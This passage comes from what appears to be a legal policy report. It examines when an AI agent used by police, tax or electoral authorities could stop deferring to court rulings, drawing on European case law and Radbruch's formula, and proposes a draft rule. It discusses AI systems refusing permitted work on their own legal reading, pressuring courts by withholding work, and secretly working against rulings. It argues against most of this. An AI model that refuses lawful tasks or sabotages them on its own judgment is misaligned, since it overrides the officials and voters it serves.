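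Some participants in the Cambridge workshop feared that the proposal would also distract attention from developers. If the law imposed duties directly on AI agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues want, a company might blame its agent for a wrong that the company could have prevented. Others argued that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair decision on whether an agent had broken the law might require giving it a lawyer and a right to appeal. The proceedings accept that this seems correct. At present, an agent that thinks a court has misread the law cannot appeal and can only tell a person who might be able to.

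## What the cases share and how an AI differs from a court

European judges who think another court has misread the law can rule that they will stop following that court, though they rarely do. No AI agent can make such a ruling. The table compares five forms of conditional deference, three of which the German Constitutional Court developed.

| | *Solange II* (1986) | *Honeywell* and *PSPP* (2010, 2020) | Identity review (2015) | *Bosphorus* (2005) | *LM* (2018) |
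|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defers to whom | German Constitutional Court to the EU Court of Justice | German Constitutional Court to the EU Court of Justice | German Constitutional Court to EU law | European Court of Human Rights to the EU | A court asked to surrender a suspect to the courts of the requesting state |
| Court-level condition | EU protection of rights stays generally comparable | None | None | EU protection of rights is equivalent | The requesting state's courts are independent |
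| Case-level rebuttal | None | An obvious breach of EU powers that shifts the balance against member states | A violation of human dignity or another unamendable principle | A manifest deficiency | A real risk of an unfair trial for this suspect, in addition to the court-level failure |
| Who carries the burden | The complainant or the referring court | The complainant | The complainant | The applicant, until there are substantial grounds for doubt | The suspect, though the judges must also ask for information |
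| Does the other court get a hearing first? | Yes | Yes | Not in 2015, when the judges saw no conflict with EU law | Yes, on any serious new question, or the presumption does not apply | Yes, through a request for information |
| How often deference has ended | Never | Once, in 2020 | For the first time in 2015 | Once, in 2021 | Not in Celmer's case, the leading one |
| What followed | The court relied on its other two kinds of review | The ECB gave reasons and bond purchases continued | A German court had to reconsider an extradition | France had to pay Moldovan €5,000 | Ireland surrendered Celmer |

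### How the tests combine

The rulings differ mainly in whether deference depends only on the whole system or also on the single case. Under *Solange II*, deference ends when there is a court-level failure. Under *Bosphorus*, it ends when there is either a court-level failure or a failure in the case at hand. Under *LM*, it ends only when both occur.

Suppose a respected, independent court approves a plainly inhuman punishment. *Bosphorus* would allow an outsider to disregard that ruling, but *Solange II* and *LM* would not, because the court as a whole is sound. Now suppose a captured court correctly decides a dispute about a garden fence. *Solange II* and *Bosphorus* would allow an outsider to examine the ruling afresh, but *LM* would not.

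Celmer lost because he had to prove both that Poland's court system was failing and that the failure would affect his own trial. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* quotes Justice Donal O'Donnell's view that a suspect must show that this particular trial "would not be a trial before an independent court". About 45 other Irish cases awaited the result, according to The Irish Times' *Extradition ordered of Polish man in controversial landmark case*. If proof of systemic failure had been enough, the judges' finding would probably have settled most of those cases too, whatever the charges and whoever was going to try them.

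### Thresholds, reasons and remedies

All five rules set a high threshold for ending deference, partly because losing parties would otherwise ask for a second hearing every time, and partly because refusing to defer can also wrong people. *European Arrest Warrant and Fundamental Rights* (2024), a case-law factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes a complaint by the children of a man killed in Spain in an attack by a unit that claimed to belong to the Basque terrorist group ETA. A suspect had fled to Belgium. Spain sent three arrest warrants between 2004 and 2015, and the Belgian courts refused them because they feared Spain would violate the suspect's rights.

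In *Romeo Castaño v. Belgium* (2019), the Strasbourg judges held that Belgium had violated the right of a murder victim's children to an effective investigation of the killing when it refused to surrender a suspect. A risk of inhuman prison conditions could justify refusing, but the Belgian courts had relied mainly on international reports. They had not made a detailed, up-to-date examination or identified a specific risk to this suspect. The judges added that Belgium could still refuse to surrender the suspect if it had proper evidence of such a risk.

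In *Dorobantu*, also from 2019, the EU Court of Justice held that once judges find substantial grounds for fearing inhuman prison conditions, they may not weigh that risk against the efficiency of the warrant system. The high threshold therefore concerns only the quality of the evidence.

The courts also gave public reasons and limited their remedies. In 2020 the German judges listed the economic effects that the European Central Bank had failed to weigh, so the bank knew what it had to answer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), its press release on the ruling, explains that German authorities may not help to develop or carry out acts that exceed the EU's powers. But the remedy also required the government and parliament to take active steps against the programme, and if the bank had not supplied its reasons,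 the Bundesbank would have had to arrange to sell the bonds it already held.

### What a reviewing court has and an AI lacks

The German court got its power from a constitution. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), the majority wrote that no other court could take over its duty to protect the rights in the Basic Law. The Frankfurt judges in the maize case were independent, legally trained and had read the whole file, yet they could not set the Community rule aside themselves. A police department's AI is more like those judges than like the Constitutional Court, and its credentials are weaker than theirs. This is a strong argument against letting an AI overrule anyone, but a weaker one against letting it decline a task, since even a clerk can do that without a constitutional mandate.

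Judges also answer to a legal community that reads their reasons and criticises them, as it did at length after *PSPP*. An AI can write ten pages of reasons in seconds, but perhaps only one police officer will read them. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people would need a way to tell whether an agent was trying in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or only rationalising. Lawyers test judges for this by comparing their decisions over the years. Researchers could test an AI faster by giving it the same case again with the parties' politics reversed, which nobody can do with a judge. But they would need access to the model the police actually use and its record of refusals.

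Another difference is that courts can bargain with each other. Farahat and Violante (2025), in *Promoting European Constitutionalism?*, describe the German court of the first two *Solange* rulings as "self-confident and mission-minded". In their view, it wanted to shape European law, arguably on the German model. The Italian Constitutional Court also bargained when it objected in 2016 to *Taricco*, an EU Court ruling that told Italian judges to disregard time limits on prosecuting some serious VAT fraud. The EU Court gave a more conciliatory answer the following year. Even the angry exchanges are quick and public. Three days after *PSPP*, the EU Court restated that it alone could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law, and the Commission president backed it two days later (European Sources Online, *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*).

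An AI should not copy *Solange*'s combination of threat and reward, the part many scholars admire most. Courts will not negotiate with a police department's software, and they probably shouldn't. A widely used model that withheld its work until judges improved their case law would be exerting power over the courts. Anthropic's instruction that Claude's objections should aim at non-participation, rather than at controlling what happens, seems meant to prevent this.

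An AI is also much easier to change than a court. The Polish government needed about a year to take control of the Constitutional Tribunal, and each step left a dated public record that the Strasbourg judges could later use. A developer can change how its model reads a constitution in one update, and outsiders may not find out until the model's answers change. Developers need this access to correct the model's mistakes, so removing it would be dangerous. But because they have it, an AI's refusal to follow a court is never independent of the company that trains it.

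Users can mislead an AI as well. A judge normally hears both sides. Moldovan succeeded in Strasbourg because Romania's own letter about his cell was in the file, where both sides could comment on it. The police AI hears only from the police, so an officer could paste in a forged judgment or leave out the appeal that overturned a real one. A user who disliked a ruling could claim that the government had packed the court. An AI with a search tool can usually check whether a judgment exists. Establishing within one conversation that a court had lost its independence would be much harder, since it took lawyers years in the Polish case.

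### The same mistake in every copy

Suppose 500 police departments each have to decide whether to follow a ruling, and whoever decides has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. If 500 lawyers decide independently, about 50 departments will get it wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 30 and 70. If every department relies on the same model, and the model gives the same answer each time, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 500 get it wrong and a 90 per cent chance that none do.

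The average number of errors is 50 either way, but the consequences differ. If 50 departments wrongly reject the ruling, the other 450 still apply it, and the disagreement shows that there is a question to settle. If all 500 reject it, they have in effect suspended it nationwide. The difference is smaller in practice, because human lawyers attend the same law schools and follow the same official guidance, and copies of a model may respond differently to different instructions. But the judgments of 500 copies of one model are still much closer to one opinion than to 500 independent ones.

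If the model wrongly keeps following a captured court, every copy also makes that mistake. A supreme court's errors apply everywhere too, but the court rules after a public argument, and a legislature can often respond. Correlated error is therefore a reason to keep some people or systems in each department that can reach a different conclusion, but it is not in itself a reason to defer.

### Declining is less than striking down

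The comparison with courts works better for the remedy. A court can declare a rule inapplicable without declaring it invalid. An AI that declines to send a warrantless request to a phone company interferes even less, because the officer can still send the request by hand.

The 1974 dissenters objected that this distinction is only a matter of words. Whether their objection applies to an AI depends on who else can do the work. If the department still employs people who know how to write these requests, the refusal delays an officer by perhaps an hour. If it has dismissed them, and every other department uses the same model, the refusal prevents the police from using the ruling at all. The same refusal might therefore be modest in 2026 but not ten years later.

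German practice also suggests some limits. The Bundesbank had up to three months before it would have to stop taking part, which gave others time to respond. An AI that stopped halfway through an urgent search for a missing child would give nobody that time. The German government and parliament also had to work against the act they objected to, but an AI that declines a task should not go on to work against it.

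### Three positions

Unconditional deference is the view that an AI should treat the highest court's final ruling as settled. The rule is easy to predict, and a user cannot defeat it by telling the AI that a court is corrupt. It leaves people to correct bad rulings through appeals, legislation and constitutional amendments. European experience gives it some support, because dishonest courts can also use exceptions written for honest ones. Lang and colleagues note that captured courts in Hungary and Poland have cited German case law to justify their own defiance. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech, two scholars of EU law, have therefore argued for dropping conditional acceptance of EU law and returning to its straightforward primacy. Lang and colleagues ask in reply why abuse by captured courts should oblige properly functioning ones to change.

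Unconditional deference does worst when a government has captured the highest court and AI agents do most of the state's work. If such a court upheld the cancellation of an election, every agent would help to cancel it, and there might be few human officials left to refuse. The rule also isn't simple to apply, because even an AI that never questions a court needs a test for recognising which court's rulings count. An AI at the Bundesbank in May 2020 would have faced contradictory final rulings from the EU's Court of Justice and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. An AI in Poland, where people have disputed since 2015 who lawfully sits on the Constitutional Tribunal, would first have to decide which judges' rulings to accept.

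Supporters of conditional deference can point to forty years of practice. The German court has kept to *Solange II* since 1986, and the Strasbourg court has found the *Bosphorus* presumption rebutted only once. In nearly every case, then, conditional deference has settled disputes as well as unconditional deference would have. It has also let judges object in the rare case where they thought something had gone badly wrong, and the system has survived their objections.

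However, bad rulings are rare, which creates a difficulty for an AI. Suppose that one final ruling in a thousand deserves to lose deference, and that an AI recognises 95 per cent of those but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 rulings, it would correctly reject about 10 and wrongly reject about 200, so roughly 95 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. To be right even half the time, it would have to reject no more than about one sound ruling in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever bad rulings are rare, and it is a good argument for a threshold for refusing deference that most people would find frustratingly high.

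Conditional deference works worst when a court declines slowly, because each step has some legal excuse and honest observers disagree about how serious the steps are together. A strict test for ending deference may then never be met. *The Curious Case of Artur Celmer* argues that both Irish courts misapplied the EU Court's test and set a worrying precedent for surrendering people to states that do not respect the rule of law. A looser test would make the AI take sides while the facts were still in dispute, and every copy would take the same side.

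*Reliance on the AI's own reading.* The best argument for this position is that an AI may come to read law better than judges do. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI agents may at some point overtake humans at legal reasoning. An AI also has no career to protect and no disciplinary hearing to fear. Regulators could test it on thousands of hypothetical cases before anyone used it and publish its answers, whereas prospective judges usually evade a senate's questions. In any case, an agent must rely on its own reading when no court has ruled on the question.

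This position is weakest on a close constitutional question that a court has already settled, such as the phone-records case, where the argument from settlement is strongest. Reasonable lawyers disagree about the answer, so better legal reasoning may not produce one that everyone has to accept. If the police AI followed the dissenters, the losing side in court would win in every department that used the model, even though no voter or judge had changed anything.

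Conditional deference seems the best of the three, but only if the threshold is strict enough that the AI almost never refuses. It then gives the same result as unconditional deference except in emergencies. If the threshold were loose, the AI would end up relying on its own reading.

### Power for whoever writes the condition

Some people would reject this conclusion because any condition gives power to whoever writes it or trains the AI to apply it. The history of *Solange* suggests that it does give them power. Farahat and Violante think the German judges acted in 1974 partly to protect rights and partly because they feared losing influence to ordinary German courts, which could have bypassed them by sending questions to Luxembourg. The court also interpreted its own tests loosely in *Solange II* and again in *PSPP*. A company that wrote a condition for its AI and also trained the AI to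 interpret it would have at least as much discretion.

But the alternatives also give someone power. If the AI relies on its own reading of the law, the developer's training influences its answer to every legal question, not only its decision about when to stop deferring. Unconditional deference leaves the developer much less discretion, though it must still decide which courts count and what makes a ruling final. The remaining power goes to whoever controls the court, which works well if the judges are independent and terribly if they aren't. A company that sells the same model in both kinds of country can't choose the right rule for each without judging their courts.

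The form of the condition also affects how much power it gives. Anyone can check the date on which a seat on the Polish tribunal fell vacant, but applying "generally comparable protection" requires much more judgment. If the condition can only lead a model to refuse to take part, the developer can block police action but not order it, though a veto over every police department in a country would still be formidable. Developers can already change how their models treat courts, with or without a written rule. A published condition at least lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with a text and complain when the two differ.

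None of this answers the objection when the developer is a party to the case. Suppose a court ordered an AI company to stop selling its model to the police, and the model then concluded that the court no longer met the condition for deference. If the company could rewrite that condition on its own, it would be judging its own case, even if it were innocent and the model were right. Two judges on the Polish tribunal did much the same in 2017, when the tribunal ruled on the law that had admitted them to the bench.

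## A presumption of judicial correctness for an AI and what would rebut it

A developer has less room to judge its own case if it publishes the condition for deference in advance and cannot change it during a dispute. The following draft rule was written for this report, and most of its parts come from the European rulings. No court, legislature or AI company is known to have adopted it.

1. *Check the ruling.* Confirm that the court really issued it, and that no appeal or later decision has suspended or replaced it.
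2. *Check the court.* Find out whether a body on a list published in advance has found that the court lacks independence or that its judges hold their seats unlawfully. If no such finding exists, the court meets the condition.
3. *Presume that the ruling is right.* Act on it even if the AI reads the law differently. Disagreement never rebuts the presumption, however confident the AI is.
4. *Allow a narrow case-level rebuttal.* If the court meets the condition, stop deferring to a single ruling only when it has one of a few listed defects, and only when the defect is obvious without repeating the court's reasoning. If the court fails the condition, a manifest deficiency in the ruling is enough.
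5. *Limit the response.* State the objection, refer the matter to a responsible person and, if that does not resolve it, decline to take part. Do not deceive anyone, sabotage the task or work against the ruling.
6. *Do not transfer the deference.* Losing trust in a court is no reason to adopt the government's view of the law.
7. *Restore deference.* Follow the court again once a listed body finds that it meets the condition.

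Under this rule the police AI would send the request for phone records. The ruling is genuine and final, no listed body has found against the court, and a close vote about privacy is not a defect. The AI could still tell the officer that it finds the dissent more convincing.

The first step needs a more reliable record than a model's memory. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* notes that courts increasingly receive filings with legal citations that AI has invented. Kolt and colleagues suggest letting AI systems consult regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction while they work. These databases could also record appeals and findings about courts.

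Even a court with full powers of review follows something similar to the third step, which may look too generous to judges. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights repeated that it is not its job to deal with a national court's errors of fact or law unless those errors may have infringed Convention rights. An AI has no power of review, so it should not be quicker than that court to act on such errors.

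The sixth step protects honest courts and guards against dishonest ones. Suppose a government loses a case and tells every agency that the court is corrupt. If an AI that stopped trusting the court followed the government instead, ministers could win by spreading doubt. Under the draft rule, the most they could get is a refusal from the AI. And if a government has packed a court, an AI that followed ministers instead would still give them the result they wanted from that court.

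An AI that has stopped deferring to a court still needs some view of the law. It could use the rulings the court gave while it met the condition for deference, as the Strasbourg judges did with the Polish Tribunal's judgments of 2015 and 2016, and the rulings of other courts that still meet it. It should also keep applying most of what the captured court decides. Neighbours disputing a fence, for example, need an answer, and nobody else has a better claim to give one. The AI has reason to look more closely only at rulings in which whoever controls the court has a stake.

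Restoring deference is hard because findings against a court go out of date. The EU Court's 2025 judgment on the Polish Tribunal concerned a situation from before the new judges arrived. An expiry date on each finding would solve this but would let a captured court regain deference by waiting. It seems better to keep the finding in force and require the listed body to review it at fixed intervals.

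### Which defects should count

Six grounds for rebuttal recur in the cases and in arguments about them. Some would be much easier for an AI to recognise than others.

| Possible ground | What would show it | Effect under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | The court's own records | There is no ruling to defer to |
| Bribery | A judgment that sets the ruling aside | None until a court has found it |
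| No jurisdiction | The law that defines the court's powers | Rebuttal if the gap is obvious |
| No hearing | The ruling or the case file | Referral to a person, and refusal only if the harm is grave and irreversible |
| Captured court | A finding by a listed body | The court fails the condition |
| Removal of an unamendable principle | The constitution and the ruling, side by side | Rebuttal if the ruling abolishes the principle outright |

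Forgery is the easiest ground for rebuttal to check. The AI should ask the court itself whether a ruling is genuine and not rely on the official journal alone. In 2016 the Polish government refused to publish two genuine judgments, and an AI that treated every unpublished ruling as a forgery would have helped the government suppress them.

A reader cannot tell from the text of an opinion, however good or bad, whether the judge took a bribe, and losing parties have a strong motive to allege bribery. Most legal systems leave a corrupt judgment in force until another court sets it aside. An AI should likewise treat the judgment as valid until then, while passing the evidence to someone who can start the process of having it set aside.

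A lack of jurisdiction can be obvious, for example if a family court annuls a national election. But courts normally decide the limits of their own powers, and the *PSPP* dispute showed that deciding whether a court has exceeded them can be as hard as deciding the case itself. An AI that reopened every doubtful question of jurisdiction would soon be acting on its own disagreement with courts again.

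The absence of a hearing does not always mean that a court acted wrongly, since judges lawfully issue search warrants and emergency protection orders after hearing only one side. Even when a court wrongly makes a final ruling this way, the person who lost can often ask it to reopen the case, and the AI can tell the official in charge about that option. Refusal makes sense only when there is no time for such a request, as when a deportation flight leaves tonight and the file shows that nobody told the passenger about the case.

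Capture of the court is the most important ground for rebutting the presumption and the worst one for an AI to assess alone. In *Abusive Judicial Review*, Landau and Dixon (2020) study judges who help dismantle democracy. One of their main examples is Venezuela, where the Supreme Court nullified the legislature's powers after the opposition won control of it in 2015. They count a decision as abusive only if it significantly harms the minimum core of electoral democracy, meaning free and fair elections with some independent checks on the government, and the judges intend that harm. Partisan rulings do not qualify unless they make elections systematically unfair.

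Both parts are hard to apply. Landau and Dixon reject checklists because the same change, such as a longer presidential term, can be harmless in one country and ruinous in another, and sometimes the difference is clear only in hindsight. Judges who damage democracy may also have acted honestly. They may have believed that the text left them no choice, misjudged the consequences, or given way so that the court would survive to resist something worse. Landau and Dixon use the example of Thailand, where between 2005 and 2015 constitutional judges invalidated an election, removed three prime ministers and disqualified the largest party, all in cases aimed at one populist leader and his allies.

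Tushnet (2021), reviewing a later book by the same two scholars, accepts their basic criterion but argues that they "go astray as they try to apply it". If specialists who have spent years on these cases disagree about them, a police department's software should not try to settle the matter during a conversation. The draft rule therefore relies on findings that other bodies made after hearing evidence.

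The removal of an unamendable principle should rebut the presumption only when a ruling openly abolishes the principle, for instance by holding that human dignity no longer limits what the state may do. A broader ground would be hard to apply, because Germany's unamendable principles are not always clear and many constitutions have none. A captured court could also claim to be defending such a principle. Landau and Dixon note that judges who attack democracy often borrow doctrines designed to protect it.

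### Radbruch's formula and the border guards

A ruling can be monstrous without touching any clause that a constitution protects from amendment. German lawyers have a threshold for such cases, which they owe to the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch. In 1946 German courts had to decide what to do with people who had acted under Nazi law. Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, argued that any statute has some value because it creates legal certainty, and that certainty is itself part of justice. A properly enacted statute therefore prevails even when it is unjust, with two exceptions:

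- *Intolerable injustice.* The statute must give way if its conflict with justice reaches "such an intolerable degree" that it counts as flawed law.
- *No attempt at justice.* If lawmakers deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice, the statute was never law at all. His examples include the statutes that treated human beings as subhuman.

Radbruch thought that the first line could not be made any sharper, but that the second was perfectly clear. He also feared that his own formula might weaken legal certainty. He wanted only a higher court or the legislature to invalidate statutes, not every judge.

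Radbruch expected even less of people who carried out judgments. A newspaper had reported that two executioner's assistants in Halle were condemned to death for their work, one after taking part in 931 executions. According to the report, they had acted willingly because an assistant could stop at any time. Radbruch disagreed with the outcome, writing that an executioner does not have to verify that a sentence is legal and that the law cannot punish him for failing to resign.

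An AI that carries out court rulings is more like the executioner than the judge, so this argument counts against letting it examine the rulings. But Radbruch was deciding whom to punish, and he did not say that an executioner's assistant who quit would have done wrong. The newspaper held it against the two men that they had been free to stop, and non-participation requires only that freedom.

The formula came up again after German reunification, when courts tried the East German leaders and border guards responsible for shooting people who attempted to escape to the West. The official count of deaths was 264. The defendants relied on East German statutes that allowed shooting to prevent serious crimes. The wording of these statutes resembled West German law, but in practice guards had orders to "annihilate" people who crossed the border if they could not stop them in any other way.

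The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, rejected this defence. It acknowledged that Radbruch's criteria were too imprecise to apply easily, and used international human rights treaties to make them more specific. In October 1996 the German Constitutional Court upheld the convictions of three former members of the National Defence Council and one guard. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the German judges stressed that courts may set positive law aside only in "absolutely exceptional cases", and that a merely unjust statute may still be valid.

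The guard's case is the more useful one for an AI, because he was at the bottom of the chain of command. In February 1972, when he was 20, he and another guard fired five shots at an unarmed man swimming out of East Berlin and killed him. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints lodged by former members of the National Defence Council* (1996), the gravity of the wrong was not enough to convict an ordinary soldier. The courts had to show that this soldier, with his education and indoctrination, could recognise beyond doubt that he was committing a crime. They did so by finding that continuous fire at an unarmed fugitive was so dreadful that even an indoctrinated person would recognise it as a crime. The guard received a suspended sentence.

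In *K.-H. W. v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights held by fourteen votes to three that an East German border guard's conviction was compatible with the Convention. The court relied on international law and on East Germany's own constitution and criminal code, which protected life and denied human rights violators the excuse of following orders. It held that even a private soldier could not show "total, blind obedience" to orders that flagrantly violated these principles. It did not rule on Radbruch's formula. One dissenting opinion objected that the guard was not responsible for the gap between his country's written law and its practice, and that volunteering for three years did not prove allegiance to the border regime.

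These cases suggest how to word the last defect on the list. A ruling should lose deference if, judged by the country's own written law or by human rights treaties, it requires an injustice so extreme that an ordinary person would recognise it at once. This test is far harder to meet than Strasbourg's test of manifest deficiency. Codrut Moldovan met the Strasbourg test because Romania, in its own letter, offered him too little space in his cell, but nobody would say that the French ruling on his surrender had ceased to be law. Under the draft rule, an AI in Riom could have pointed out the figures to an official and would then have prepared the surrender papers.

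That result is uncomfortable, because Moldovan was right. Any defence of it has to rest on an AI being worse placed to judge than the German courts were. The German judges applied Radbruch's formula years after the events, with complete files and lawyers on both sides. An AI would have to apply it immediately, usually after hearing only one side, and would make many more mistakes.

### Why the AI should look at the court first

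The share of an AI's refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on which court it is examining. Where bad rulings are rare, most refusals are mistakes. If 10 out of 10,000 rulings are manifestly deficient, and an AI catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, 9 of its 209 flags are right, or about 4 per cent.

Now suppose that listed bodies have found serious problems with a particular court, and that 20 per cent of its rulings are deficient. Out of 10,000 rulings, the same AI flags 1,800 of the 2,000 deficient ones and 160 of the 8,000 sound ones. Although the AI is no better at law than before, 1,800 of its 1,960 flags are now right, or about 92 per cent.

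If *p* is the share of deficient rulings, the share of flags that are right is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). It rises quickly:

| Deficient rulings | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 92% |

When about 2.2 per cent of rulings are deficient, half of the AI's flags are correct. Below that level, an official who ignored all the flags would make fewer mistakes than one who acted on them. A finding about the court is valuable because it can move the AI from one end of this table towards the other. Thinking longer about a single ruling is unlikely to do that.

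If the AI checks the court first, it misses the 9 deficient rulings it would have caught at sound courts, but it leaves in effect 200 sound rulings it would have wrongly flagged. Every copy of the model would probably have made the same 200 mistakes. The narrow list in the fourth step lets the AI catch some of the 9. For nine in ten of its flags at a sound court to be right, the AI could wrongly flag only about one sound ruling in 10,000. Checking a judgment against the court's records might be that accurate, but weighing privacy against public safety would not be.

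The figures are invented, and the 20 per cent is the least reliable. A captured court may decide thousands of ordinary cases properly and misbehave only in the dozen that the government cares about. Its rulings could then be deficient in well under 1 per cent of all cases but in close to 100 per cent of that dozen. This is a reason to look mainly at cases in which those who control the court have a stake. The 2 per cent is unlikely to stay fixed, because a user who wants the AI to refuse will give it arguments for refusing.

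Recent experiments give some idea of how models handle legal questions, although they did not measure these rates. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. In an earlier experiment, 61 American federal judges had decided the same case. GPT-5 gave the answer that the experiment's designers considered legally correct in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, while the judges scored 52 per cent. Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because one of the two legal tests left room for discretion and some judges may have wanted to spare a badly injured woman a cap on her compensation. The older GPT-4.1 got one of the tests right every time and the other wrong every time, an example of correlated error. In *Judge AI* (2026), their earlier study of a war crimes appeal,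 GPT also kept closer to precedent than judges did. Newer models might therefore seldom reject a sound ruling out of sympathy, but they might also apply a monstrous one just as faithfully, which neither experiment tested.

### Who declares a rebuttal

The AI is often the only participant that could stop in time, because it is the one working on the task. But it usually hears only one side, and a clever user can mislead it. It should decide only whether to take part in a particular task, on the grounds in the fourth step, and should hand the matter to a person as soon as it can. Its decision should not change how other copies of the AI treat the court.

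A developer could assess a court more carefully by hiring local lawyers, studying the court for months and publishing its conclusions. However, a single update would then withdraw deference in every agency that used its model. The developer may also want contracts from the government that is in dispute with the court, or have its own case there. A foreign company that declared a country's supreme court illegitimate would cause justified resentment even if it was right. The developer should only keep the list of bodies and record their findings. Choosing the bodies also gives it some power, so it should choose them publicly, before any dispute, and use the same ones for all countries in the same treaty.

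Another court has the best claim to declare that a court has failed the condition, because it hears both sides, gives reasons and is held to those reasons in later cases. But such rulings are slow. Strasbourg ruled on the Polish doubles in May 2021, more than five years after parliament elected them, and the EU Court's judgment on the whole Tribunal took ten years. In much of the world no such court exists. The United States, for example, accepts no international court that could rule on the independence of its Supreme Court.

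Expert bodies such as the Venice Commission can act faster and cover more countries. Their opinions are not binding, but this is less of a drawback here because the AI needs reliable information about a court, not an order. Political bodies are a worse choice. The European Commission restored its trust in Poland within months of a change of government, so an AI with that body on its list would have resumed deference before most of the disputed laws had changed.

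Landau and Dixon want other countries to be more sceptical of some high court decisions. They suggest harsh sanctions for judges who deliberately destroy democracy and milder measures for those who err. Withdrawing an AI's deference should not become one of these sanctions, because it would affect everyone who relies on the court's rulings, including people who won honest cases there.

The most defensible division is for courts and independent expert bodies to make findings about courts, and for the AI to decide only whether to step back from a task. This leaves a large gap, because where no listed body has jurisdiction or interest, even a thoroughly captured court would pass the second step, and only the short list of obvious defects could rebut the presumption. A government could widen the gap by leaving a treaty, so findings that a body has already made should still count after the government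 leaves.

### A tax judgment, an eviction and a postponed election

Three invented rulings show how the rule would work. In the first, a country's highest tax court holds by three votes to two that employees must pay income tax on free bus passes from their employers. The tax authority's AI is 95 per cent confident that the statute's exemption for work travel covers the passes. The ruling costs 200,000 employees about €150 a year each.

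The AI should apply the ruling even though it is 95 per cent confident that the majority misread the statute, because the rule gives disagreement no weight. Parliament can rewrite the exemption in the next budget and refund the money. If the AI refused, whether employees owed the tax would depend on which software had processed their returns. The AI can tell the authority's lawyers why it thinks the majority was wrong. If the judgment also contained a clear slip, such as last year's tax rate, the AI should report it so that the court can correct it, which most courts have a simple procedure for doing.

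The second ruling is harsh. A court orders an 80-year-old widow to leave the flat she has rented for forty years, because the owner wants it for his son and the statute allows this. She had a lawyer, appealed and lost. The city's bailiffs use an AI to schedule evictions.

The AI should schedule this eviction. It can remind the bailiff of the tenant's age and of any power to postpone an eviction for illness or cold weather. The order remains in force under Radbruch's formula, because a statute that favours owners over tenants may be unjust but is still an attempt to balance their interests. People with legal authority to show mercy can use it, as some of the judges in Posner and Saran's comparison perhaps did. If the AI refused out of mercy, it would do the same in every case that seemed as sad, which would change the city's housing law without a vote.

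The AI should instead refuse if the statute let owners evict only tenants of one religion, because lawmakers would have deliberately betrayed equality and anyone could see this from the text. This holds even though the widow might suffer no more than before. Critics can fairly object that the rule lets an AI take part in a good deal of lawful cruelty, but so does any rule under which officials carry out judgments they dislike.

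In the third case, a president dismisses five of a constitutional court's nine judges before their terms end and replaces them. A regional human rights court finds that the new judges hold their seats unlawfully. The constitutional court then approves postponing the parliamentary election "until conditions permit". The electoral commission tells its AI to cancel the contracts for polling stations and remove the election date from its website.

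The court fails the second step, so a manifest deficiency is enough to rebut the presumption, and this one is clear. The constitution limits how long a parliament may sit, and the ruling sets no date. The AI should explain this to the commission, ask for a responsible official and decline to cancel anything. It should not secretly keep the contracts in force, contact the opposition or announce an election itself. It should also decline to carry out a presidential decree with the same content. Officials could still do the work by hand, but they would be identifiable and would have to answer for it later.

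Suppose instead that the president replaced the judges last week and no listed body has ruled. The court passes the second step. The AI could still refuse, because ending elections with no date for their return is an extreme injustice that an ordinary person would recognise. This is the hardest use of the rule, since the AI would be acting without any outside finding, and it depends on the word "indefinite". Real rulings are seldom so plain:

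- In early 2024 Senegal's parliament voted, on a bill from President Macky Sall, to move the presidential election from 25 February to December. JURIST's *Constitutional Court of Senegal sets presidential election for March after multiple delays* (2024) reports that the court struck this down. It also rejected a date in June, because Sall's term ended on 2 April.
- In Kosovo, according to Telegrafi's *Constitutional Court rules* (2026), the court annulled the president's decree dissolving parliament in March 2026. It gave members 34 days to elect a new president, after which parliament would dissolve automatically and early elections would follow. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Court Gives MPs Another Month to Elect New President* adds that the judges were unanimous, and that the ruling party gained time.
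- In Kyrgyzstan, the court refused in February 2026 to shorten the president's six-year term, reasoning that the 2021 constitution could not apply retroactively. Asia-Plus' *Kyrgyzstan’s Constitutional Court sets date for next presidential elections* (2026) reports that it set the vote for 24 January 2027.
- In Kazakhstan, the court ruled in July 2026 that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev could run again, although the new constitution allows a single seven-year term. IntelliNews' *Kazakh observers view Tokayev’s option to seek another presidential term* (2026) notes that Tokayev had asked for the ruling himself.

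The last three rulings all suited someone in power, but none postponed an election indefinitely, so the AI would defer to these courts unless a listed body had found against one of them. This might sometimes help a president stay in office unfairly. Landau and Dixon are suspicious of loosening term limits but say it does not always damage democracy, and an AI with only one side's documents could not tell when it does. The Senegalese court's test for postponements is better because anyone can check whether a vote will take place before the current mandate ends.

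A government that knew the rule could still postpone an election by six months at a time, naming a new date each time. A second postponement should therefore make the AI refer the matter to a person, but should not by itself make it refuse, because there may be a serious justification for the delay. Ukrainian law, for example, forbids elections under martial law, which parliament repeatedly extended after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. An AI that treated repeated postponements past the end of a mandate as indefinite would have refused to help Ukraine's electoral commission follow that law.
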